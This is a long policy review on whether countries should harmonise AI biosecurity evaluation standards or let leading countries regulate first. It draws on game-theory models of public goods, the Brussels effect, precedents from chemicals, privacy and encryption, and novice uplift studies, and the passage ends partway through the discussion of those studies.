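# International coordination on AI biosecurity: common evaluation standards or stricter rules in leading countries first

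## The dispute and what a common standard could cover

International coordination on AI biosecurity is the attempt by governments to align how they test and restrict AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, presents both sides of the central dispute in consecutive sentences. It recommends that policy-makers strive to harmonise their oversight standards, because differing standards invite regulatory arbitrage (moving an activity to the country with the laxest rules) and conflicts over digital trade, as had already happened with encryption and data privacy. It then adds that countries with the most advanced AI should prioritise effective evaluations, "even if they come at some cost to international uniformity".

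A government can follow both pieces of advice if the others agree quickly; otherwise, it has to decide whether to wait. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, Tom Inglesby, one of the authors and director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said the United States and other leaders in the field should first set up their own governance systems, with international harmonisation as the eventual aim. This sequence doesn't settle how much uniformity governments should give up, of which kind, or for how long.

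In the rest of the article, Bloomfield and colleagues propose national laws of fairly modest scope. Tests before release would be compulsory for only two kinds of model: those trained with very large computing power (they suggest more than 10^26 operations, a figure then in a US executive order) on very large amounts of biological data, and those trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. An agency could send such a model to an independent evaluation, regardless of who had paid for the work, and impose safety measures if the results called for them. Officials would set thresholds in advance, so that everyone could see when a model had crossed one. Where a direct test would be dangerous, evaluators would use a harmless stand-in. Officials would favor openness when deciding on restrictions, which would leave most biological research alone. Bloomfield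 and colleagues did not expect the models of 2024 to pose substantial risks by these measures.

They want requirements to be mandatory because academics work under pressure to publish quickly, often know little about biosecurity and have no standard way to assess the risk. Publication is also hard to undo. The makers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, left some viral data out of its training as a precaution and then published its weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and alter a model. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained it on data from a harmless family of viruses. A follow-up article by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), addresses the data used to train such models. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported a warning that developers still often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

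### What a test measures, and what can follow from it

A biological capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help with, tasks that matter for making a biological weapon. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes the main forms. In an automated test, the model works through a fixed set of tasks, such as multiple-choice questions. In red-teaming, people or other models try to get the model to show harmful abilities. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

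Automated tests are cheap and easy to repeat in another country. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, but only they measure how much a model adds to what its user could have done without it. Governments seldom call for uplift studies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds them in only two documents: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a 2024 methods document from the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

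The right test also depends on the kind of model. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns from many kinds of material and answers in text. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data and may output DNA and RNA sequences, as Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at the US research organisation RAND, explains in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Such a model can't be tested with written questions, so Pannu and colleagues expect evaluators to set it computational tasks.

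Testing each kind alone can also miss risks that arise when they are used together. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents, which plan and use software on their own, may come to operate biological tools for people who lack the expertise. The Forum represents leading AI developers, the firms that make these agents. A common standard written only for chatbots would leave out much of what Bloomfield and colleagues set out to regulate.

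Responses to a worrying result vary widely. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach the "High" level of its own scale. It described its response as training models to handle risky requests safely, monitoring use and tightening security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). For biological tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. A regulator could go further and delay a release or forbid a company to publish a model's weights.

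Test results often don't clearly show that a model is dangerous. In 2025 several companies added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Governments may disagree about whether such a finding justifies restricting a model or allowing it.

### Five things that countries can make common

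Countries can agree on test methods, reporting, thresholds, legal duties, and mutual recognition (accepting another country's results or approvals as their own). They can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. Suppose a company has built a chatbot called Heron and wants to offer it in countries A and B. Heron and its figures are invented.

| What could be common | Country A | Country B |
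|---|---|---|
| Test methods | 200 questions, agreed marking, agreed effort to get the model's best performance; Heron scores 62% | The same test; Heron scores 62% |
| Reporting | Agreed template, which gives the margin of error (about 55% to 69%) | The same template and margin |
| Threshold | 50% | 70% |
| Legal duty above the threshold | Only vetted users may have the full biology functions | The company must notify a ministry |
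| Mutual recognition | Accepts only tests by its own institute | Accepts tests run in A |

Both countries' measurements are correct, but A allows only vetted users to access Heron's full biology functions, while B allows anyone with an account. Someone turned away in A can try to sign up in B. Displacement is the share of blocked misuse attempts that move this way. If B also lets the company publish Heron's weights, A's rule protects very little.

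Governments have made the most progress on **test methods**. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union, finished its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to always judge answers by the same criteria. It allows more flexibility in elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated tries. Elicitation may have to differ between models because a prompt that works well on one may reveal little about what another can do. Two institutes could therefore both follow the guidance and report different scores.

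The guidance also leaves out red-teaming, agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover the decisions a regulator has to make. The members will work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

**Reporting** is probably the easy part for most subjects, but not for biology. Canada's institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. It generally prefers openness but makes an exception for biology, where evaluators should withhold dangerous questions and answers and publish only how they built and checked the set. They may still show the contents to vetted recipients who need them. Outsiders therefore have to take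 much of a biological result on trust, as do foreign governments whose institutes are not among those recipients.

**Thresholds** are harder. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the written biology thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the lower level the wording nearly coincides: each company worries about a model that gives substantial help to people of modest skill or resources. At the upper level, which concerns help to experts, Google DeepMind publishes no equivalent and OpenAI had not yet turned its wording into a published test. The authors then tried to get from words to a number by way of expected harm:

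risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the harm if it does. Experts can use records of past cyberattacks to estimate all three, but practically no such records exist for sophisticated biological attacks, so they have to estimate each term without outcomes against which to correct their estimates.

P poses a separate problem because it is the product of the chances of getting through each stage of a long process. In a hypothetical two-stage process, a model that raises the chance of success at the easy stage from 0.8 to 1 increases P by a quarter, but P cannot exceed 0.01 if the chance at the hard stage stays at 0.01. A high score on questions about the easy stage is therefore weak evidence about the risk. Anterola and colleagues consider this reassurance temporary, since automation and better tools are already making the hard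 stages easier. They conclude that nobody can yet defend a common biology threshold, because no existing test is at once hard enough to separate the leading models, accepted across the field, and broad enough to cover the whole process.

They also give a real case from April 2026 of similar capabilities being judged against different thresholds, though in cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two runs of ten and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI's policy called for extra protections, but Anthropic's had no cyber threshold, so the stronger result triggered no formal step under it.

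A threshold changes nothing until a law attaches a duty to it, and governments can expand their testing capacity for years without creating one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists EU money for evaluation, a larger Canadian institute and a proposed baseline of safety tests in Singapore, and notes that none of them obliges a developer to do anything. Governments also have a legitimate reason to attach different duties to the same score. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, points out that many proposals let test results decide whether a company may deploy a model, even though it may be unclear what a given result means for policy.

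*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes a deep form of **mutual recognition** for AI, in which a system certified in one market may operate in another if it meets a shared baseline. Chemicals regulation has used a shallower form since 1981, in which countries recognise only each other's test data. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data system of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, a safety test done by agreed methods in one member country counts in all of them, but each country can still set its own level of protection. The OECD estimates that without the system a second country would reject 30% of the test data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides, and that its chemical safety programme as a whole saves about €309 million a year net.

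The OECD's system for chemical safety testing is the best working example of countries sharing tests while keeping their own rules, but it makes the prospects for AI look somewhat better than they are. A toxicity test remains useful when new chemicals appear, whereas some of the biology question sets are already too easy for the leading AI models. The OECD's members also inspect one another's monitoring programmes, and AI testing has no equally established arrangement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a country index, scores joint evaluations separately from mutual recognition and cross-border enforcement. This is sensible because a country can do well on joint evaluations without having either of the other two.

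### The positions

One argument for agreeing on common standards first is that stricter rules in one country may push risky activity to others. RAND (2026) found that several of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot compare thresholds, a company can adopt weaker triggers while claiming to match its rivals, which puts pressure on the rivals to follow. Governments that compete for AI investment could face the same pressure. Common work would also give national agencies a shared understanding of the danger, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends for that reason that international bodies develop common benchmarks and ways of assessing threats. Companies would welcome some of this work, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*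 (2025).

Supporters of stricter rules in leading countries first argue that development of biological models is concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States, so strict rules there would reach many of the models that matter. They also argue that international agreement is slow, even among friendly countries. OECD countries began joint work on chemicals in 1971 and took ten years to reach the binding decision on test data. The OECD warns that consensus may become slower as the issues grow more complex and more parties join. RAND's finding about acting alone supports the other side, but RAND also cautions that some protections will take years to build and that waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap.

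There is a further argument which seems to me stronger than either, namely that harmonisation needs something to harmonise.

The OECD's common test guidelines often began as one government's national guideline. A country that acts first on AI biosecurity can similarly supply a first draft of a common standard, if it publishes its methods and keeps them open to change. It also bears the consequences of its mistakes. For the United States, the Belfer Center at Harvard warns that overreach could slow biomedical and AI innovation, while weak rules could permit catastrophic misuse.

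A common floor, meaning a shared minimum that countries may exceed, lies between the two. Anterola and colleagues define harmonisation as a minimum plus a shared way of measuring, with any company free to be stricter. Applied to countries, this would let leaders act without waiting for the rest. But it requires an agreed minimum, which Anterola and colleagues could not derive for biology. Activity that a leader's stricter rule forbids could also still move to countries that apply only the floor, so the approach works only if the floor by itself stops the most dangerous uses.

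Some critics reject the choice. An early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that governments should not regulate AI models, because software spreads, thresholds based on computing power soon become outdated and attackers ignore the law. It said governments should instead control physical steps such as DNA synthesis and use diplomacy to spread those controls. Some of its evidence is now dated, because it relied on a study that found no significant benefit from the language models of the time, and by 2025 companies could no longer rule out such help. Its point that rules are hard to enforce still holds for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But physical controls also vary between countries, so the same dispute arises over them.

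Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, made the narrower objection in Axios that governments need to understand what biological models can do before they regulate them. This counts against early restrictions more than against compulsory tests, because tests are one way to gain that understanding.

### What evidence could settle

The two sides disagree about facts as well as values. They make different guesses about how many would-be attackers would switch to a laxer supplier, how long an international agreement would take, whether other countries would copy a leading country, and whether an evaluation score means the same thing in different countries.

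Strategic models, which treat governments or companies as players in a game, can show how large displacement would have to be before acting alone stopped being worthwhile, but not how large it is. Surveys of models, suppliers and AI safeguards come closer to measuring displacement because they show where a blocked user could go, though not whether the user would go there. Controlled tests can establish whether a particular model helps people with a particular task, and whether two institutes get the same result, but nobody can check those results against attacks that have not happened.

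The record of national rules shows what other governments did after a leading country adopted rules, but it is short, and a few years without an attack prove little when such attacks are so rare. Earlier biological, chemical and nuclear regimes offer decades of experience on whether strict rules spread. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because inspectors can count nuclear material, while anyone can copy a published model. Expert judgement has to stand in where data are missing, and is uncertain for the same reason. Past negotiations are better evidence of what governments will sign than of what they will enforce.

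## What strategic models say about acting first or together

Economists studied the choice between leading and waiting long before it arose for AI, mostly in relation to pollution. In their strategic models, each government does what is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do.

### How national efforts add up

Protection from a pandemic is a public good: every country benefits from it, including those that did nothing to provide it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. How strong that reason is depends on how the separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. If country i contributes xᵢ, the total available to everyone, X, may be

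- the sum (summation): X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, as with cuts in greenhouse gases;
- the smallest contribution (weakest link): X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), as with the links of a chain;
- the largest contribution (best shot): X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), as with the search for a vaccine, where one success is enough.

Hirshleifer showed that countries fall least short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule, further short under summation, and furthest short under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that slackens leaves every country worse off, itself included, whereas under the best-shot rule, as in the search for a vaccine, each country can hope that another will succeed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), people played all three versions in turn for money, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

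When protection depends on the country that does least, no country gains by doing more than the others. If all countries expect little effort, each therefore does best by making little effort itself. A country that visibly moves first can change that expectation, but only if the others want the protection and can afford it.

AI biosecurity has elements of all three. Test methods come close to best shot, since an evaluation that one institute develops well can serve every institute that receives the details. The leader has no reason to wait for the others, who may all be waiting for it to act. Open-weight models come close to weakest link. Once a capable model without protections is free to download, other models' refusals do little to stop a user who is willing to switch. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, makes the same point about DNA orders, where a single lax supplier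 can defeat the other suppliers' checks.

AI models that users can reach only through a company's own service fall somewhere between summation and weakest link. Someone refused by one company has to know of a laxer service, get an account there and find that its model is as good. The position between the two rules depends on displacement, the share of refused users who switch. If none switch, the rule is summation, and each country's effort counts in full. If all do, the rule is weakest link, and a strict country achieves nothing until the others match it.

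### Waiting or acting: a worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that misuse of AI in biology carries an annual risk of 100 units, of which 75 run through models from country A and 25 through models from country B. A can adopt a strict rule at once, which blocks 80% of its own share, or 60 units. A fraction d of those 60 moves to B and does as much harm there as it would have done in A. The remaining risk each year is

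15 + 25 + 60d = 40 + 60d.

A can instead wait for a common floor, which blocks 50% of attempts in both countries but takes three years to agree. Over five years, waiting lets through 100 attempts a year for three years and 50 a year for two, a total of 400. Acting alone lets through 5(40 + 60d). The two totals are equal at d = 2/3, so acting alone still lets fewer attempts through if three-fifths of the attempts A blocks move to B.

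But A can also act at once and keep negotiating. If d = 0.5, acting at once leaves 70 units a year. If the floor then takes effect on time and A keeps its stricter rule, A's models account for 15 units a year from then on. B blocks half of the 55 units it faces (its original 25 plus the 30 that moved), which leaves 27.5, so the yearly total falls to 42.5.

| Course of events, with d = 0.5 | Each year before the floor | Each year after | Five years | Ten years |
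|---|---|---|---|---|
| A waits for the floor | 100 | 50 | 400 | 650 |
| A acts at once and the floor still arrives | 70 | 42.5 | 295 | 507.5 |
| A acts at once and this prevents the floor | 70 | 70 | 350 | 700 |

Over five years, A does better by acting even if it wrecks the agreement, but this is not true over ten years, because each year without the floor leaves A 20 units worse off than if it had waited. A government that looks only one or two elections ahead will therefore underrate the damage that a broken negotiation can do.

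The higher the displacement, the less risk to the floor A can accept when acting first. At d = 0.8, acting first totals 367 over five years if the floor arrives and 440 if it doesn't, so A should act first only if it thinks the chance of wrecking the agreement is below about 45%. If acting first doesn't endanger the floor, it is no worse than waiting at any value of d, provided that A may relax to the floor once it arrives.

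Three years is also an optimistic guess, since the OECD's members took ten years to reach their binding decision on chemical test data. If negotiation took ten years, the total over the decade would be 1,000 for waiting and 700 for acting alone at d = 0.5.

The example leaves out how a strict rule would hinder legitimate research, which could be the main objection to the rule. It also treats the floor as equally effective whenever it arrives. If the attempts that moved to B run on open-weight models, a floor introduced in year three won't remove copies people have already downloaded. Finally, the example holds fixed B's reaction to A's rule and the rule's effect on the likelihood of a floor, the two things a real government would most like to know.

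### How other countries react

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, gave the classic pessimistic answer. In his model each country benefits from the total reduction in a pollutant, X, with each further unit worth a little less, and pays a rising cost for its own reduction, xᵢ. Left to itself, it stops at the point where one more unit would cost it as much as it gains:

Bᵢ′(X) = Cᵢ′(xᵢ)

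A country that considers only its own interest ignores what others gain from its effort, so total effort is too low. If one country does more than its own interest requires, the problem shrinks, further effort is worth less to the others, and they cut back. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) shows that a country reduces its own effort by between zero and one unit for every extra unit from abroad. The leader's extra effort therefore raises the total, but by less than the leader added.

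*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) presents an example with five countries. When the leader raises its effort from 30 to 40, the other four each reduce theirs from 47 to 46. This offsets four of the leader's ten extra units, so the total rises only from 218 to 224. The best joint result would be about 400, so the leader's sacrifice closes very little of the gap.

Hoel's other result is that acting first can weaken a later agreement. What a country can get from a negotiation depends on how well off each side would be without a deal. If the leader has already committed to large cuts, the others lose less if talks fail, so they can hold out for easier terms. The final agreement may then be weak enough that total emissions end up higher than if the leader had waited. Although this is a possibility in the model and not a general law, it is the best theoretical reason to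 fear that acting first could undermine a common floor. Brandt adds that a government gains if others believe its costs are high, because they will then do more themselves. It may therefore be tempted to do very little before the talks to make its costs look high.

Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, split a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into free riding, an effect of changed incomes, and carbon leakage, in which polluting production moves to the country without the cuts. Free riding is as possible in AI biosecurity as in climate policy, since B may relax because A has made the world safer. Leakage corresponds to displacement, but displacement also increases what a rule in B can achieve, which works against Hoel's conclusion. In the worked example, a 50% rule in B would have blocked 12.5 units a year before A acted. After A's rule has pushed 30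 units to B, the same rule blocks 27.5, more than twice as many. This gives B's government more reason to act if it cares about harm done with B's models or about being blamed for it.

Hoel deliberately left out the possibility that other governments might follow a good example. Sturm and Weimann tested whether people do so with 120 economics students, in groups of five that each played ten rounds for money. The students imagined themselves as heads of delegations at a conference on emissions, and had learned beforehand both the selfish solution and the best joint one. In half the groups, one player chose first and the others saw that choice before making their own.

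Theory predicts that such a leader will do less, because it can count on the followers to make up part of the difference. In ten of the twelve groups, the leaders instead chose a level at or near the best for the group as a whole. In three of those ten, the followers followed the leader's example almost to the end. In the other seven, most followers took advantage of the leader's effort, and cooperation decayed. Average total effort was higher with a leader (297 and 282 in the two versions of the game, against 247 and 251 without one), but groups varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Leading did not raise the leaders' own earnings.

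An experiment with twelve groups of students who could not talk to each other or sign agreements is weak evidence about governments. It does show that people can understand exactly why everyone should follow a leader's example and still not follow it. The example was also easy to observe and copy in the laboratory, unlike a rule about AI models.

Brandt offers a better reason to expect other governments to follow, which is that the first mover can reveal what it knows about costs. Suppose a measure costs about the same everywhere, and only one government has found out that the cost is low. Saying so won't prove it, but the government can adopt a measure so strong that only a government that knew the cost was low would choose it. The others then lower their own cost estimates and do more.

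This fits compulsory testing quite well. If a country required tests before release and its companies neither left nor fell behind, other governments would learn something about their own likely costs. It fits restrictions on open-weight models less well, because a country whose companies sell access to their models gives up much less under such restrictions than one whose companies publish them. Brandt also identifies a curse of the first mover, in which the country that leads tends to be the one that expects the strongest response from others, and is therefore the most likely to have overestimated it.

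### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Waiting for a common minimum standard makes sense only if countries would keep to it. No world authority can compel them, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing: each member must do better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined two models of such treaties and found that in both, a treaty achieves little more than no treaty would when many countries share an environmental resource.

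*A Theory of International Co-operation* refines this result by showing that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, from fewer than three in some cases to 200 or more in others. Cooperation among all the world's countries holds only when the gains from it are small.

Punishing a country that leaves an agreement is difficult because it also hurts the countries that carry out the punishment. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that coalition members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining. But the more valuable the cooperation, the harder it is to believe that members would suspend it. This threat is especially hard to believe in biosecurity. If B broke a common minimum standard, A would be very unlikely to respond by removing the AI safeguards from its own models, because that would raise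 its own risk of a pandemic.

A floor could also survive because it requires very little. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* lists three incentives countries need if a treaty is to achieve much: to join with a deep commitment, to stay in, and to comply. Countries will readily stay in and comply if they have committed only to what they were already doing. In the worked example, the floor blocked half of all attempts. A floor that blocked a tenth would be easier to agree on, but waiting for it would be much worse than acting alone.

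*Earth stewardship* describes how an international agreement can turn a dilemma, in which each country gains by defecting, into a coordination problem, in which each prefers to do its part as long as most others do. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this partly by threatening to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Countries that supply nuclear technology similarly attach conditions to their exports. For AI, members might deny computing services or customers to developers that ignore the minimum standard. The threat is credible because members would lose some trade by carrying it out but none of their own protection.

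Cooperation may also be easier because only a few countries develop the most advanced models, and a small group can sustain agreements that a large one can't. *Transnational Public Goods (2001)* found that countries can also design self-enforcing arrangements that leave everyone better off when the outcome depends mostly on the lowest contributions. Governments also have little reason to cheat on some of the things they want to harmonise. Once most institutes mark a test the same way, an institute that marks it differently mainly makes its own results harder to use. Barrett's pessimism therefore applies much more to burdensome legal duties, such as a ban on publishing certain model weights, than to common test methods.

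### Strict rules that spread through markets

A leading country may not need an agreement if companies also follow its rules abroad. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose strict car-emission standards spread to other places. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect for the European Union. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal.

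The effect is de facto when companies offer the compliant product outside the EU because one version is cheaper than two. It is de jure when other governments write similar rules, which they may do because they admire the EU's rules, because international bodies have adopted them, because companies that already comply lobby for them, or because the EU makes trade depend on them.

Siegmann and Anderljung give five conditions for the de facto form. The market must be large and have many multinational companies, so that leaving it is unattractive. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The regulator needs the skill to write and enforce workable rules. Customers must keep buying the product even when compliance makes it more expensive or less useful. Keeping a second, non-compliant version must be expensive.

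Whether a country's stricter biosecurity rule spreads abroad depends largely on whether companies can comply in that country alone. If a rule requires a company to leave certain data out of a model's training, the company would have to train a separate model for markets without the rule, so it would probably apply the rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether compliance required changes early in training. A rule that gives only vetted users the full biology functions is less likely to spread, because a company can apply it only to accounts in one country. Siegmann and Anderljung expected outright prohibitions to spread least, because a prohibition removes a product from one market without creating a compliant version to sell elsewhere.

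Open-weight models make almost every condition harder to meet. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose in the strict country. A compliant version does not stay compliant either, because retraining it often costs much less than building a new model, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. Control over market access still gives the strict country some leverage where the developer also sells a hosted service, or where large firms refuse to build on a model that their country's law forbids, but it gives none over an anonymous person with a downloaded copy.

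Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect on China was less likely, because most of its leading technology companies did little business abroad and those that did already had separate products for home and abroad. Since then, Chinese developers have become leading publishers of open-weight models, which people in other countries can use even if the developer does no business there.

A country where developers are based, like the United States, can act more directly by applying its rule to everything those developers release, wherever the users are. It then doesn't need a Brussels effect to cover their releases abroad, and displacement is limited to users who switch to a foreign rival.

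Bloomfield and colleagues named data privacy and encryption as warnings of what happens when rules diverge. The two cases teach rather different lessons.

In data privacy, a strict rule in a large market did spread. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, 58% of popular websites offered American users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, according to a study that Siegmann and Anderljung cite. Six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, soon adopted similar rules. China passed a law in 2021 that gives comparable protection against companies, though not against the state.

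The United States negotiated Safe Harbor, an arrangement that spared its companies some European requirements. The EU's highest court struck it down in 2015 and its successor in 2020, each time leaving thousands of firms unsure whether they could lawfully move data across the Atlantic. Harmonisation would avoid this kind of conflict over digital trade.

Privacy is also only partly a case of acting first. The EU's 1995 directive followed an international agreement, the Council of Europe's Convention 108, and some scholars credit the convention with much of the later spread of privacy laws. Copying a law can also have little practical effect. Siegmann and Anderljung note that more than a dozen countries copied the EU's rules on liability for faulty products, which had led to few significant court cases even in the EU.

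The United States fared worse as the leader on encryption. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies responded by selling a strong version at home and a deliberately weakened one abroad, so the rule did not produce a common standard. Foreign developers offered strong encryption too, and campaigners carried the source code of one program out of the country as a printed book. The United States dropped most of the controls in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

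The American rule failed because others could write encryption software themselves and copy it for free. A hosted AI model resembles the privacy case, because the company that controls it wants customers in every large market. A published model is more like encryption software, except that a few skilled programmers could write an encryption program, while training a leading model takes money and computing power that few organisations have. A rule applied to developers before publication can therefore still work, in a way that encryption controls never could.

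### When a weak floor lowers safety

The worked example assumed that a floor would do no harm, even if it came late. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a floor could do harm. In its model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and may make it safer. Each pays a cost that grows with the square of the safety it adds, and the two share revenue that rises with the final level of safety.

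In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.4, which is below the product's current level. Because the developer knows the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway, it stops investing in safety and saves more in costs than it loses in revenue. The specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

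Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak floor backfires in this way. Well-placed floors improve safety instead. If the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

The model has one regulator, no rival suppliers and no attackers, so it does not describe a contest between countries. It also assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product. Few customers pay extra for a chatbot's safeguards against bioterrorists, and if buyers paid nothing extra for safety, the companies in the model would provide none, so a floor could not reduce it.

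The leading developers already do a good deal voluntarily, out of conviction or to protect their reputation, and a badly placed floor could erode those efforts. A country with no leading developers may be tempted to regulate only the firms that adapt foreign models, which is the arrangement that backfires. Negotiators should compare a proposed floor with what the best companies do now, as well as the worst.

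### Contingent and demonstrated cooperation

Much of the fear of going first comes from rivalry, above all between the United States and China. ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation between them. In contingent cooperation, each government acts only if the other does. Arms control works this way because a country that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each government does something it wants to do for its own reasons and gives the other evidence that it has done so. This can gradually build enough trust to make harder bargains possible.

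Contingent cooperation needs a way to make promises binding. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models a version in which each country promises to add to its own emissions cuts in proportion to the other's. Binding promises increase the total cuts, but if both countries are free to go back on them, emissions return to what they would have been without the promises.

ChinaTalk gives DNA-order screening as an example of demonstrated cooperation. Neither the US nor China wants a pandemic to start on its territory, and requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders would not set either country back in AI. Each could require the checks at home and publish how much of the market they cover. The figures would not be perfectly comparable, but this would matter little because neither country's safety measure depends on an exact match. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese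 AI policy whom ChinaTalk quotes, expects the most important steps on AI safety to be domestic for now, with light coordination at most.

A government has its own reasons to find out what its country's AI models can do and to protect them from theft, so it may adopt rules for these purposes without waiting for other countries. It is less clear whether a government would ban publishing model weights on its own. One that sees open-weight models as a way to win users and influence abroad will want its rival to accept the same limit first.

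Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments exaggerate what they would lose by regulating first. Leads in AI don't last. The measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that drops its safety rules to move faster therefore gains a lead of a few months, while the dangers remain. Abiri also argues that good regulation need not slow innovation, though much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules.

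The point about short leads is persuasive, but it also supports the other side. If foreign developers catch up within months, a user whom A's rule turns away will soon find an equally capable model elsewhere. Fast diffusion means A loses less by acting first, but it also raises d, which makes acting first less effective.

Hoel's model implies a limit to demonstrated cooperation, because it starts with every country doing only what serves its own interest, and their total effort falls well short of what would be best for all. The shortfall may be smaller for pandemics than for carbon emissions, because a large country bears so much of the damage itself. ChinaTalk puts the cost of COVID-19 to the American economy at roughly $26 billion a day at its peak, which is enough to justify a good deal of prevention without any promise from Beijing. A small country with a promising AI industry has less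 at stake and more to gain from lax rules.

Some gaps also remain even if each country acts carefully on its own. A buyer could split a dangerous DNA order between suppliers in two countries so that neither supplier sees enough to be suspicious. To catch this, the two governments would have to share information about flagged orders. Both would find that embarrassing, and neither would want to do it unless the other did too.

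## Controlled tests and whether their results can be compared across countries

Each government has to test an AI model to find out how much risk it adds, whereas in the strategic models governments already know. Two governments that test the same AI model may get different results. A common threshold would then mean different things in different countries, and governments would have little reason to accept each other's results.

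### Two studies of novices

Two uplift studies from February 2026 tested whether chatbots help people with little or no biological training. Both used largely the same Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, which were current in mid-2025, but their main results seem to contradict each other.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, had the use of a fully equipped laboratory near Boston for eight weeks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked on five tasks that together model a workflow for producing a virus. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to pick, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had made them. The main outcome, registered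 in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks.

Very few people succeeded, with four of the 77 who had chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 who did not (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this too could just about be chance. It also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group had got that far. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that having a chatbot multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots lower the chance of success, to 2.62.

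One possible reason for the small effect is that the chatbots often got specifics wrong in one of the harder tasks, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. People who used the chatbots more heavily did no better at growing cells.

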